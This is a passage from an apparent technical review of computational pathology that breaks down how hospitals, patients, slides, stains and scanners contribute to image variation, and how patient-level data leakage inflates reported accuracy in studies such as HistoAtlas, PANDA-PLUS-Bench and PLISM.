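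### Hospital and cancer type in HistoAtlas

For slides, a more direct approach is to measure tissue features and divide up their variance. *HistoAtlas* (Bannier, 2026) measured 38 features, such as the area of tumour nuclei and the density of immune cells, on 6,745 H&E slides of 21 cancer types from The Cancer Genome Atlas. In this analysis, the source site (the hospital that supplied the tissue) accounted for 44.7% of the variance, cancer type for 32.7% and everything else for 22.6%.

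At face value, the hospital matters more than the type of cancer. But most hospitals in the archive contributed mainly one cancer type, as Bannier points out, so the two shares overlap. The method of calculation makes this worse:

1. Bannier condensed the 38 features into at most ten principal components, which are weighted combinations of features that capture most of the variance.
2. For each component, he calculated the share of variance that lies between hospitals, ignoring cancer type. He then calculated the share that lies between cancer types, ignoring the hospital.
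3. He counted whatever remained as residual, or zero if the two shares added up to more than 100%.
4. He rescaled the three shares to add up to 100%.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose two hospitals supply only breast cancer slides and two others supply only colon cancer slides. Suppose also that cancer type explains 60% of the variance, differences between hospitals that treat the same cancer explain 10%, and differences among patients at the same hospital explain 30%. Because each hospital supplies only one cancer type, the hospital's share in step 2 includes the variance explained by cancer type and comes to 60 + 10 = 70%. The shares for cancer type and hospital then add up to 130%, which leaves nothing for the residual, and rescaling turns them into 46% for cancer type and 54% for hospital.

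| Source of variation | True share | Share by the HistoAtlas method |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer type | 60% | 46% |
| Hospital, within one cancer type | 10% | 54% |
| Everything else | 30% | 0% |

The published 44.7% is therefore compatible with a much smaller effect of the hospitals themselves.

Bannier's analysis within each cancer type avoids this overlap. The hospital accounts for a median of 20.6% of the variance, ranging from 2.7% in adrenal cancer to 29.1% in oesophageal cancer. Even these figures may be too high, because small groups differ by chance. If n slides come from k hospitals that do not differ, the expected share of variance between hospitals is still (k − 1)/(n − 1). For example, if the 107 ovarian slides in HistoAtlas came from 12 such hospitals, the hospitals would appear to explain an expected 11/106, or about 10%, of the variance.

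However, the 38 features describe cells and their arrangement and don't directly measure colour, which is where laboratories might differ most. Part of the hospital's share may also come from its patients, for example if one hospital operates on more advanced tumours.

That leaves about 80% of the variance within a typical cancer type. This remainder combines differences between patients, differences between slides of the same patient, and errors in detecting cells. Bannier kept one slide per patient to avoid counting anyone twice, and no analysis of such data can separate the three sources.

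*Slide Selection Introduces Sampling-Induced Prediction Uncertainty in Digital Pathology AI* found that models predicting the protein HER2 and a recurrence score could classify a breast cancer patient differently depending on which of the patient's several slides was used. The researchers could not determine how much of this variation came from the tumour and how much from slide preparation.

### The patient's share in repeated sections

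To measure how much of the variation comes from differences between patients, researchers need several sections per patient. Ziai, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *CD8+ T cell infiltration in breast and colon cancer*, cut up to eight sections from each of 25 tumours and stained them with an antibody for CD8, a marker of the immune cells that kill tumour cells. They measured the percentage of cells that stained positive. Differences between patients accounted for 99.2% of the variance, or 95.8% without the two most extreme tumours. The intraclass correlation was 0.99, so eight sections from one tumour are equivalent to 8/(1 + 7 × 0.99), or about 1.01, independent sections.

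This value is close to the maximum, partly because of the study design. All the sections from a patient came from one block at intervals of about 25 µm, so the first and last were less than a fifth of a millimetre apart. Blocks from different parts of a tumour would probably differ more. Each block was also fixed only once, so any effect of fixation counts towards the patient's share.

The intraclass correlation can vary widely with the method of measurement. *Digital quantitative tissue image analysis of hypoxia in resected pancreatic ductal adenocarcinomas* reports values of 0.73, 0.68 and 0.33 for a stain that marks tissue short of oxygen, with one section per tumour, depending on the software that measured the stain. The first value comes from 92 patients and the other two from 10, so the software is not the only difference. A low intraclass correlation can also result from noisy measurement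 rather than from similarity between patients.

The meaning of the statistic also depends on what varies within a patient. *Pitfalls in assessing stromal tumor infiltrating lymphocytes (sTILs) in breast cancer* reports intraclass correlations of 0.70, 0.89 and 0.76 from three studies in which pathologists estimated the amount of immune cells in breast tumours. The remaining 11 to 30% of the variance comes from disagreement between pathologists, whereas in the CD8 study the remainder came from variation between neighbouring sections.

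When patients come from several places, differences between laboratories add to the variation. *An Image Analysis Solution For Quantification and Determination of Immunohistochemistry Staining Reproducibility* covered ten antibody stains, and its results varied most between sites and least within a single staining run. All of these studies except the one on breast tumour scores used antibody stains, so their percentages do not apply directly to H&E.

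### Slides and diseases in embeddings

Diagnostic models work with embeddings, and two patches may have similar embeddings because they show the same disease or because they come from the same slide. *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* examines this in six foundation models, using 50 patches from each of 1,000 H&E slides of breast, lung and colon cancer.

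The researchers measured the distance between every pair of patch embeddings within a batch of slides. They then used Cliff's delta to compare distances within a slide to distances between slides. Cliff's delta is the probability that a randomly chosen within-slide distance is smaller than a randomly chosen between-slide distance, minus the probability that it is larger. A delta of 0 means the slide makes no difference, and 1 means patches from the same slide are always closer than patches from different slides.

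The delta for slides was between 0.60 and 0.76, so a pair of patches from the same slide was closer than a pair from different slides in 80 to 88% of comparisons. The delta for diseases was 0.12 to 0.21, or 56 to 61% of comparisons, after the researchers excluded pairs from the same slide. A network trained on ordinary photographs had lower deltas, 0.37 for slides and 0.07 for diseases. Training on pathology images therefore seems to make embeddings more specific to both the disease and the slide.

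Some of the slide-specificity comes from colour. Stain normalisation reduced it by 5.5 to 20.5% across the six models, but reduced disease-specificity proportionally more in every model, by 10 to 39%. The remaining slide-specificity could come from the tumour or from technical differences that recolouring does not remove, such as section thickness and focus. Patches on one slide share a patient, a hospital and a staining run, so the delta does not separate these two causes.

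A classifier can still diagnose accurately when disease-specificity is low. The distances use all the numbers in an embedding, but a classifier can rely on the few combinations of numbers that vary with the disease.

### Recognising a patient from an image

If slides differ consistently between patients, a network should be able to recognise whose slide it is seeing. Ganz and colleagues trained networks to identify the patient from an H&E slide, using two datasets of lung cancer and one of meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain. Each dataset had 209 to 244 patients with at least two slides each. During training, the researchers randomly altered the stain colours to discourage the networks from relying on them.

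The F1 score, which combines missed and false identifications, was 50% and 52% for the lung datasets and 62% for meningioma. The best meningioma network identified the correct patient 65% of the time, compared with about 0.4% for guessing. All the meningioma slides came from one hospital, so hospital signatures cannot explain this result. However, most slides from one patient came from the same operation, and the laboratory probably prepared them on the same day.

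Thirty-nine of the meningioma patients had more than one operation, on average almost four years apart. When Ganz and colleagues trained the networks on slides from each patient's first operation and tested them on slides from later ones, the best network was right only 14% of the time. That is far better than guessing, but a large fall. The later slides came from a different staining run, and from a tumour that had regrown or was new. Ganz and colleagues conclude that their method is more likely to identify tumours than patients.

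Chest X-rays are much easier to match to a patient than tissue slides. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, trained a network on the NIH collection, which has 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 people. When the network searched for the X-ray most similar to a given one, it found another of the same person 99.6% of the time. In a separate test of whether two X-rays came from the same person, its AUC was 0.994. It could still recognise people from X-rays taken ten or more years apart. On other collections, its first match was correct up to 94% of the time.

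The slide and X-ray tests are not equivalent. Ganz and colleagues had about 1,000 slides per dataset, compared with more than 100,000 X-rays, and their networks chose from a fixed list of patients instead of matching pairs of images. A chest X-ray also shows bones that barely change in an adult, whereas a slide shows a tumour that a surgeon has since removed. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that slides are more specific to the patient than radiological images, and if anything they suggest the opposite for chest X-rays.

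### MRI slices from one person

MRI provides another test of how much images from one person resemble each other. A brain scan has many slices, and splitting them at random puts most people in both the training and test sets, as happens with shuffled patches.

In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) compared this with a split that kept each person's slices together. They trained three networks to distinguish people with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from healthy people. The ranges in the table cover the three networks.

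| Dataset | People | Accuracy when split by person | Accuracy when split by slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS, Alzheimer's | 200 | 66–69% | 94–99% |
| ADNI, Alzheimer's | 200 | 66–70% | 95–97% |
| PPMI, Parkinson's | 200 | 47–48% | 94–96% |
| Versilia, Parkinson's | 34 | 43–54% | 93–98% |
| OASIS with random labels | 200 | 49–53% | 94–96% |

Yagis and colleagues found that the inflation was 29 to 55 percentage points, depending on the dataset. For individual networks, it ranged from 25 to 55 points.

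In the last row, which is the most informative, the researchers labelled each person "patient" or "healthy" at random, so nothing in the images could predict a new person's label. Yet accuracy was about 95% when they split the data by slice. The networks must have matched slices to people whose labels they had already learned. If a network recognises a fraction q of the slices and labels the rest at random, its accuracy is q + (1 − q)/2, so 95% accuracy requires q = 0.9.

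The size of the inflation is a poor measure of how much people differ, because it also depends on how difficult the diagnosis is. The Parkinson's networks did no better than chance on new people, which left room for an increase of about 50 points, while the Alzheimer's networks were already nearly 70% accurate on new people. Slices from one scan also share a machine and a session, so this test, like the one with slides from a single operation, does not isolate the effect of differences between people.

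The error has affected published research. *Using a ResNet-18 Network to Detect Features of Alzheimer’s Disease* reports an attempt to replicate accuracies of up to 99.99% on functional MRI. The researchers came close to the original results only when they allowed slices from the same person on both sides of the split, and even then their median accuracy was 84%. According to the review *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, about 31% of the studies it covers used slices or patches, and few of those using such networks reported whether they had split the data by person.

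### What a comparison on one scale would require

None of these studies measured slides and radiological images on the same scale. The evidence supports only the narrowest version of the claim, that the colours of H&E slides are less standardised than CT values. This difference follows from how the two technologies work, and it does not extend to MRI or ordinary X-rays. Good evidence also shows that slides differ strongly from one another in ways unrelated to the diagnosis, but so do X-rays and MRI scans. It is still not known whether differences between patients account for a larger share of the variation in slides than in radiological images, or whether pathology models lose more accuracy on new patients than radiology models do.

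A fair comparison would also need slides and radiological images that cover a similar range of tissue. Ayala, Adler and colleagues (2023), in *Spectral imaging enables contrast agent–free real-time ischemia monitoring in laparoscopic surgery*, filmed the kidneys of ten patients with a camera that records 16 bands of colour. In a mixed-effects model, the patient explained more of the variance than whether the kidney had a blood supply. In their earlier study of healthy pigs, however, most of the variance was between organs and little was between individuals. Ayala and colleagues suggest that disease made the human kidneys more varied. But the pig study compared several organs, and large differences between organs would reduce the share of variance due to individuals. Similarly, patients could account for a smaller share of the variance in CT scans of the whole abdomen than in slides of one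 tumour type because the scans include more kinds of tissue, even if the imaging method had no effect.

Ovarian tumours would be a good place to try this comparison. *Radiomics analysis of ultrasound images*, a study of masses in and around the ovary, used the intraclass correlation to test how consistent each image feature was across four ultrasound images of the same tumour. The Leeds collection has an average of about four slides per patient, so researchers could calculate the same statistic for slides of ovarian carcinoma. They would need to use the same version as the ultrasound study, which is for the average of four images and gives higher values than the version for single images. For instance, the single-image value of 0.64 in the worked example becomes (4 × 0.64)/(1 + 3 × 0.64), or 0.88.

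## Experiments that hold whole patients out of training

Slides differ between patients in ways unrelated to the diagnosis. To find out whether a model uses these differences, researchers train it twice, once with a patch-wise split and once with a patient-wise split. The patch-wise split shuffles all the patches, so one patient's patches can end up in both the training and test sets, while the patient-wise split keeps all of a patient's patches in the same set. If the model scores higher with the patch-wise split, it benefits from having trained on other patches from the same patients, which is a form of data leakage.

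Such a model can recognise the patient and repeat the diagnosis it learned for them, or it can use the patient's other patches as a reference to subtract the patient offset. Recognition helps only if all or most of a patient's patches have the same label, whereas a reference can help even when the labels vary.

### Patch-wise and patient-wise splits of the same slides

Bussola, Marcolini and colleagues (2021), in *AI slipping on tiles*, made this comparison using more than 27,000 patches from 556 slides and 374 people in three public datasets. The first dataset contains normal tissue from 11 organs, and the task was to name the organ. The second contains heart muscle from people with and without heart failure. The third, BreaKHis, contains breast tumours, which the models had to classify as benign or malignant and then into eight subtypes. The researchers fine-tuned a network pretrained on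 everyday photographs and trained a small classifier on its embeddings. The table gives the average accuracy per patch in cross-validation, in which different parts of the training data take turns as the test set.

| Task | People | Patch-wise split | Patient-wise split | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organ | 83 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.1 |
| Heart failure | 209 | 98.0% | 92.7% | 5.3 |
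| Benign or malignant breast tumour | 82 | 99.5% | 87.0% | 12.5 |
| Breast tumour subtype | 82 | 95.9% | 67.9% | 28.0 |

Bussola and colleagues report that leakage can inflate scores by up to 41%. This matches the last row if they mean a relative increase, since 95.9/67.9 = 1.41. The absolute increase is 28 percentage points.

The organ task has almost no inflation because organs look so different that models make few errors even on new patients. The same would happen in the earlier worked example if the class means were 6 apart instead of 2, with accuracy of 99.9% on new patients and nearly 100% on known ones. The subtype task is at the other extreme, with an average of only about ten patients per subtype.

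Part of the difference may also arise because a patient-wise training set gives the model fewer tumours to learn from. It leaves some patients out entirely, whereas a patch-wise training set includes patches from nearly every patient.

Bussola and colleagues tested directly for patient recognition by giving each person a random label, shared by all of that person's patches. They scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. The coefficient stayed close to 0 with the patient-wise split. With the patch-wise split, it was 0.11 for the heart slides, 0.35 for the breast slides with two labels and 0.23 for those with eight. The classifiers therefore recognised some patients, but much less reliably than the networks trained on brain MRI slices. Their accuracy was 64% on the breast slides with two random labels, compared with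 about 95% for the MRI networks on random labels.

The inflation in accuracy can shrink when patch predictions are combined into one diagnosis per patient, which is what pathologists need. When the majority prediction across each person's 11 heart patches was used, cross-validation accuracy was 98.4% with the patch-wise split and 98.1% with the patient-wise split. On a separate test set, the figures were 99.5% and 95.1%, but that difference amounts to about two people.

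How much accuracy drops on new patients also depends on what the network learned beforehand. When Bussola and colleagues first trained it on normal organs, patient-wise accuracy rose from 92.7% to 97.8% for heart failure and from 87.0% to 94.1% for distinguishing benign from malignant breast tumours. Accuracy barely changed for the eight breast tumour subtypes.

Published accuracies on BreaKHis vary partly because research groups split the images differently. Bussola and colleagues cite a patch-wise result of 99.3% for distinguishing benign from malignant tumours. Priyanka, Narendra and Rao (2026), in *A patient-aware benchmarking of CNN and transformer architectures*, held out whole patients and obtained 91 to 93% from nine networks, with no significant differences between them. These figures are probably a little high, because they kept the version of each network that scored best on the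 held-out patients.

### Lung cancer mutations and splits by slide

Keeping each slide on one side of the split does not prevent leakage if patients have several slides. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) cites a reanalysis of a well-known model that predicts mutations in six genes from slides of lung adenocarcinoma. The model's developers had divided slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas at random. The archive often holds several slides from neighbouring parts of one tumour sample, and it records mutations once per patient, so all of a patient's slides have the same mutation labels.

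The reanalysis used the original code and slides from 438 patients. Splitting the data by slide gave results close to the published ones for most genes. Of the 98 test patients, 52 also had slides in the training set and 46 did not. For almost all the genes, the AUC was much higher for the 52 than for the 46. The same trained model produced both sets of predictions, so a difference in the amount of training data cannot explain the gap.

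The group also retrained the model with all of each patient's slides in either the training set or the test set. Its AUCs on new patients were similar to those for the 46 unseen patients in the first analysis. The result for any single gene is imprecise because there were so few patients, but both analyses indicate that the published scores overstated how well the model works on new patients.

Splitting the ovarian slides from Leeds by slide would have caused the same trouble. Patients there had about four slides each on average. If researchers put a random 80% of the slides in the training set, a test slide from a patient with four slides would have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.2³) of having at least one other slide from that patient in training.

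Leakage matters less when each patient has examples of every label. In *Tumor-area mitosis proportion as an image-derived mitotic phenotype*, Yilmaz Gunes and Cifci (2026) trained a network to find patches with dividing cells in squamous cell lung cancer, using 512 slides from 478 patients. The network's AUC was 0.92 with a patch-wise split and 0.89 with a patient-wise split. Every slide had at least two dividing cells, but most patches had none, so recognising the patient would help little in labelling a particular patch.

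### Leakage in published work

Readers often cannot tell whether leakage affected a published score. *Reproducibility of deep learning in digital pathology whole slide image analysis* describes an attempt to reimplement published models and reports that none of the original papers gave enough information to rule out leakage. Some public datasets cannot be split by patient. According to *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, one archive has 1,224 images from 230 patients but no record of which images belong to which patient.

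The review *Artificial intelligence and triple negative breast cancer* advises researchers to split the data by patient before they cut patches, normalise colours, select features or tune settings. If they select features using all patients and split afterwards, the test patients have already influenced the model.

Vision-language models, a newer kind of model that answers written questions about slides, have the same problem. Zhang, Kang and colleagues found that 83.1% of the test patients in WSI-Bench, a widely used benchmark, also appear in its training set. All the patients in another test set also appear in the WSI-Bench training set, although researchers have used that test set to evaluate models on supposedly unfamiliar data.

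To estimate the effect on scores, Zhang, Kang and colleagues tested a published model on a benchmark that includes both known and new patients. Accuracy was 3 to 8 percentage points higher for known patients in each of four subsets of questions. This evidence is weak because new patients account for only 14 to 58 questions per subset, and the subsets overlap, so they are not four separate tests. In the largest subset, the difference of 3.8 points has a standard error of about 7. Patients were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups may also differ in how hard their slides are.

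### Prostate cancer slides from one hospital

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) rules out differences between hospitals by using nine slides from nine patients at one Dutch hospital, Radboud. The slides come from PANDA, a competition in grading prostate cancer.

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the arrangement of its glands, in Gleason patterns 3 to 5. The distinction between patterns 3 and 4 can determine whether a patient is treated or only monitored regularly. Ebbert and Della Corte started with 546 slides and kept the nine that had more than 30 patches each of benign tissue, pattern 3 and pattern 4. One of these slides also has pattern 5. The nine slides supplied 2,770 patches.

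The researchers computed embeddings with seven foundation models. They classified each test patch by a vote of the five labelled patches with the most similar embeddings. To measure within-slide accuracy, they used 80% of a slide's patches as labelled examples and tested on the other 20%. To measure cross-slide accuracy, they used eight slides as labelled examples and tested on the ninth. They also measured how often they could identify a patch's slide from its embedding. Guessing would be correct 11% of the time.

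| Foundation model | Within-slide accuracy | Cross-slide accuracy | Gap (points) | Slide identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow | 72% | 51% | 21 | 81% |
| Virchow2 | 72% | 47% | 25 | 81% |
| UNI | 77% | 52% | 25 | 85% |
| UNI2 | 72% | 48% | 24 | 85% |
| Phikon | 75% | 48% | 27 | 85% |
| Phikon-v2 | 72% | 47% | 25 | 85% |
| HistoEncoder | 80% | 60% | 20 | 90% |

Ebbert and Della Corte report a gap of 20.2 points for Virchow2, but its accuracies of 71.8% and 47.2% differ by 24.6 points. With this correction, Virchow2 has the fourth-smallest gap instead of the second-smallest, and the overall range is still 20 to 27 points.

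All the slides came from one hospital, so differences between hospitals do not explain the gap. A shortage of labelled patches does not explain it either, because the cross-slide test had about 2,460 from other patients, while the within-slide test had only about 250 from the same slide. The smaller set was still more useful, as the theory of effective sample size predicts. Recognising the slide is not enough to determine a patch's label, because every slide contains at least three classes. The advantage of known slides must therefore come largely from having a reference in the same tissue.

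A simpler explanation for some of the gap is that the classes are unevenly distributed and the most common one differs between slides. Based on the published patch counts, always guessing a slide's own most common class would be right 55% of the time on average, while always guessing pattern 4, the most common class overall, would be right 46% of the time. A classifier that made no use of the images could therefore have a gap of nine points. Four of the seven models did hardly better on new slides than always guessing pattern 4 would.

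Neighbouring patches probably add to the gap too. The patches do not overlap, but a random split can put one half of a gland in the training set and the other half in the test set. This makes the within-slide test easier even without slide-wide effects.

Cross-slide accuracy is an average over only nine slides, so a change of 40 points on one slide would move a model's score by more than four points, about as much as separates the six general-purpose models. All seven models have a gap, but their results are not independent confirmations because they come from the same nine slides. The slides are also unusual, since fewer than 2% of the original 546 met the criteria.

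The published figures are also hard to reconcile. Ebbert and Della Corte report a median accuracy per slide of roughly 70 to 80%, depending on the model, which is well above the averages in the table. A model with an average of 47% could have a median of 70% only if its four worst slides averaged below 19%.

With one slide per patient, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the patient's tumour from the effect of how technicians cut and stained that slide. Ganz and colleagues' meningioma slides each came from a different paraffin block, and networks could still match many of them to the right patient. At least some of what identifies a patient therefore extends beyond a single block, although blocks from one operation may have gone through the laboratory together.

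Ebbert and Della Corte could still identify slides with high accuracy after converting them to greyscale, and cross-slide accuracy fell by 0.5 to 4 points. They suggest that texture, structure and file compression, as well as colour, carry information about a slide's identity.

A model can make slides easy to identify and still work on new ones. HistoEncoder, trained only on prostate tissue, made slides the easiest to identify and was also the most accurate on new slides. However, it had an advantage in the test because its patches covered about five times the area of the other models' patches.

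Ebbert and Della Corte warn that models may score 20 to 27 points lower on new patients than in validation. This drop would apply to a model validated on patches from slides that were also used in training. If the test holds out whole patients, the score already includes the drop. A classifier trained on many patients could also do better than a vote of nearest neighbours.

### Multimodal language models and similarity between patches

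In September 2026, Zhang, Li and Zhang compared pathology encoders with multimodal language models, general-purpose chatbots that accept images, in *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity*. They showed each model a reference patch and two candidates. The correct candidate was the one with the same type of tissue as the reference, and random guessing would be right half the time.

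In the within-slide test, the reference patch and both candidates came from one slide. In the cross-slide test, the correct candidate came from a different slide than the reference, while the wrong candidate came from the same slide. The researchers ran both tests on eight breast cancer slides with five tissue types, including fat, connective tissue and cancer.

| Type of model | Within-slide accuracy | Cross-slide accuracy | Loss (points) |
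|---|---|---|---|
| Five pathology encoders | 70–74% | 44–46% | 24–28 |
| Six multimodal language models | 62–71% | 53–57% | 5–16 |

The language models' accuracy fell less, but even the best of them was right only 57% of the time across slides. GPT-5 Nano's accuracy fell the least, but it also had the lowest within-slide accuracy of any model, so it had less room to fall. Two further sets of slides had no within-slide test. On the colorectal cancer set, three of the language models matched the best pathology encoder or beat it by at most three points. On the breast cancer set, every model scored below 50%.

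Results across hospitals were just as uneven. On lung cancer slides, the pathology encoders were right 18 to 44% of the time and the language models 47 to 59%. On one of the breast cancer sets, the best pathology encoder and the best language model scored within about a point of each other.

The two groups did not have quite the same task. The researchers prompted the language models to look at cells and tissue structure and to ignore staining and other technical differences, but for the encoders they picked the candidate with the closer embedding. When they removed the guidance from the prompt, cross-slide accuracy fell from 55% to 51% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 57% to 56% for GPT-5 Nano. Language may not explain the advantage, since DINOv2, an encoder trained on general images, scored 55% across slides without a prompt.

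The task is also a poor stand-in for diagnosis because a trained classifier can ignore numbers unrelated to the disease, whereas the distance between two embeddings includes them all. Suppose the embedding in the worked example contains nuclear size and ten other numbers that vary as much as nuclear size does, both between and within patients, but have no link to the histotype. The average squared distance from a low-grade reference patch to a low-grade patch from another patient is 11 × 2 × (0.64 + 0.36) = 22. The average squared distance to a high-grade patch with the same patient offset as the reference is 11 × 2 × 0.36 + 2² = 11.9. The wrong candidate is usually closer, so accuracy on the similarity task would be well below 50%. A classifier that had learned to use only nuclear size would be right 84% of the time on new patients.

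A low cross-slide score therefore means that slide-specific features affect the raw distances more than tissue type does, which is a problem for a pathologist searching an archive for similar cases. The score does not measure how often a classifier built on the same encoder would misdiagnose a new patient. Zhang, Li and Zhang did not test any of the models on diagnosis, and distinguishing fat from cancer in a single patch is a different task from distinguishing low-grade from high-grade serous carcinoma on a whole slide.

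## Experiments that stain or scan the same tissue in different ways

When each patient has only one slide, researchers cannot tell whether slides differ because of the tumours or because of how the laboratory handled them. They can separate the two causes by staining or scanning the same tissue in more than one way. To compare scanners, they scan the same glass slide on each one. To compare stains, they need a new slice for each stain, so technicians cut neighbouring slices, called serial sections, from one block of tissue.

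In the notation of the worked example, all versions of the tissue share the class effect μ and the patient offset p. Subtracting one version's measurement from another's cancels both, leaving the effect of technique, plus some patch noise if the sections do not contain exactly the same cells. If a model changes its diagnosis between versions, differences between patients cannot be the reason.

### Sarcoma slides stained in 30 laboratories

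In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a collection of this kind from sarcomas (cancers of soft tissue and bone) and tumours that resemble them. They chose one patient for each of 14 tumour types and cut 30 serial sections, each 4 µm thick, from one block per patient. Thirty NHS hospital laboratories each stained one section per patient by their usual method. The researchers then scanned the sections on three makes of scanner, producing 1,243 of a possible 1,260 images.

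They used these images only to compare colours and embeddings. The accuracies they report come from other slides, each from a different patient. They trained classifiers on 835 slides stained by the Royal National Orthopaedic Hospital, and tested them on 280 more from that hospital and 813 stained by 74 institutions. All of these slides were scanned on Aperio scanners. The accuracies in the table are averages over the 14 diagnoses.

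| Model | Same hospital | 74 institutions | Fall (points) | Significant gain from 121 outside slides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow | 92.1% | 85.9% | 6.2 | No |
| TITAN | 93.2% | 86.9% | 6.3 | No |
| PRISM | 88.2% | 81.1% | 7.1 | No |
| UNI2 | 93.9% | 84.2% | 9.7 | Yes |
| CONCH 1.5 | 91.1% | 73.7% | 17.4 | Yes |
| Path Foundation | 91.1% | 73.6% | 17.5 | Yes |
| ResNet50, not a foundation model | 82.1% | 46.6% | 35.5 | Yes |

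All seven models were significantly less accurate on the outside slides. Those slides came from different patients as well as different laboratories, so staining may account for only part of the drop. Accuracy held up for some diagnoses, such as synovial sarcoma, and was lowest for nodular fasciitis and intramuscular myxoma. A hospital offset could cause such an uneven drop, as in the worked example, where accuracy fell only for the low-grade tumours. The drop could also be uneven because the outside patients happened to have unusual examples of those two tumours.

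For the last column, Chai and colleagues added 121 slides from the multi-institution collection to the training set and retrained the classifiers. Four models improved significantly on the outside slides, including on the two worst diagnoses. Virchow, TITAN and PRISM, which had lost the least, did not. Path Foundation, UNI2 and CONCH 1.5 became slightly less accurate on the hospital's own slides. The extra slides made the training set 14% larger and added new patients, so the improvement is not purely an effect of more varied staining. Adding 121 more of the hospital's own slides instead would have shown how much of the gain came from size alone.

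### The scanner's share in the sarcoma study

Chai and colleagues tested the effect of the scanner separately. They scanned slides from eight cases of each tumour type, all stained at the Royal National, on each of the three machines. For each model, they trained one classifier per scanner and tested all of them on the same Aperio images. CONCH 1.5, Virchow, PRISM and ResNet50 were noticeably less accurate when their training images came from another scanner, while TITAN and UNI2 stayed accurate. Most of the training cases came from the collection that also supplied the test slides. If any patients were in both sets, the overlap would have helped the Aperio classifiers most, because they would have trained on images nearly identical to the test images.

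When the researchers plotted the colours of the two dyes in the 1,243 images, the points also grouped mainly by scanner, not by laboratory. UNI2's embeddings formed three groups within each diagnosis, one per scanner, whereas TITAN's hardly separated by scanner. Neither model's embeddings grouped by laboratory. Chai and colleagues conclude that the embeddings reflect biology more than technique. However, each diagnosis in this collection comes from one patient, so the 14 main groups could just as well reflect 14 individual tumours.

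They also call scanner variation a dominant source of lost accuracy. Their results do not establish this, because the foundation models' drops of 6 to 18 points occurred with the make of scanner held constant.

### PLISM and the search for matching tissue

A stricter comparison combines every stain with every scanner. Ochi, Komura and colleagues (2024) did this at the University of Tokyo to create the PLISM dataset, described in *Registered multi-device/staining histology image dataset for domain-agnostic machine learning models*. They put small samples of 46 human tissue types on one slide, stained serial sections in 13 ways and scanned each section on seven scanners, producing 91 whole slide images. They also used six smartphones to photograph the sections through a microscope.

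In an analysis of variance, the device accounted for nearly three times as much of the variation in hue as the stain, while the stain accounted for more than twice as much of the variation in saturation and brightness as the device. The analysis included the smartphones, whose hues differed from the scanners' more than the scanners' differed from one another. With scanners alone, the device's share would probably be smaller.

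To test foundation models on PLISM, researchers measure how well embeddings can match tissue across versions:

1. They compute an embedding for the patch at each position on the slide, in every version.
2. They take a patch from one version and rank candidate patches by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings.
3. They count a success if the patch from the same position in the other version is among the k most similar.

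Kaspar, Ignatov and Boeva (2026), in *DistillPath*, applied the standard version of this test, with 8,139 positions, to several recent models. They followed Filiot, Dop and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling foundation models for robust and efficient models in digital pathology*. With k = 5, guessing would succeed less than 0.1% of the time. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses an easier version with 256 candidates. Only the most similar patch counts in that version, and guessing would succeed 0.4% of the time.

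| Model | Top 5, new scanner | Top 5, new stain | Top 5, both new | Best of 256, new scanner | Best of 256, new stain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H0-mini | 80% | 22% | 11% | – | – |
| H-optimus-0 | 67% | 24% | 10% | 98% | 83% |
| Virchow2 | 52% | 20% | 8% | 85% | 70% |
| UNI2 | 42% | 12% | 2% | 94% | 76% |
| Midnight-12k | 28% | 11% | 5% | 75% | 56% |
| GPFM | 25% | 5% | 1% | – | – |

For every model, a new stain reduced success more than a new scanner did, the opposite of what one would expect from the sarcoma colour plots. Fine-tuning on other PLISM images raised the scores in the last column to 88–92%.

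Part of the difference comes from how Ochi and colleagues built the dataset. They scanned the same physical section with different scanners, but applied different stains to neighbouring sections. After alignment, matching features in serial sections were still a median of 43 µm apart, more than a third of the width of an original PLISM patch, so even an encoder that ignored colour would miss some matches.

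The stains are also unusually varied, because Ochi and colleagues selected most of them from 64 candidates for having very high or very low contrast between the two dyes. Two sections sat in haematoxylin for about 24 hours, which no clinical laboratory would do. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology models* excludes both as unrealistically intense. The scanners are fairly similar. Four are made by Hamamatsu and two by Leica, so seven of the 21 possible pairs share a manufacturer. PLISM therefore probably overstates how much more staining matters than scanning in ordinary practice.

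As in the similarity tests on single patches, a failed match does not imply a wrong diagnosis. Matching a patch to its neighbour in the same tumour counts as a failure, although a classifier should give both patches the same label.

### The same breast cancer slides on five scanners

Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, measured how scanners affect predictions. They scanned 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital, one per patient, on five scanners. Two of the scanners were the same model, and their images looked identical to the eye.

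The researchers used 14 encoders to train classifiers on breast cancer slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas. The classifiers predicted the tumour's grade and three routine markers, including the oestrogen receptor. The researchers then applied them to all five scans of each Stockholm slide. AUC stayed largely the same across scanners, but the embeddings changed and the predicted probabilities moved up or down with the scanner. None of the encoders was reliably robust, and neither larger models nor larger training sets consistently helped.

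As in the worked example, diagnoses can change even when the AUC does not. If a second scanner added 0.5 to every measurement and the threshold stayed at 0, the classifier would correctly identify 93% of high-grade patches and 69% of low-grade patches, instead of 84% of each. About 12% of patches would get a different diagnosis, although the tissue is identical. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) describes the same problem for models that detect dividing cells.

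An encoder may also remove scanner differences only in its later layers. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that H-optimus-0 matches tissue reliably across scanners only in its last few layers.

### The same lung tumours stained eight months apart

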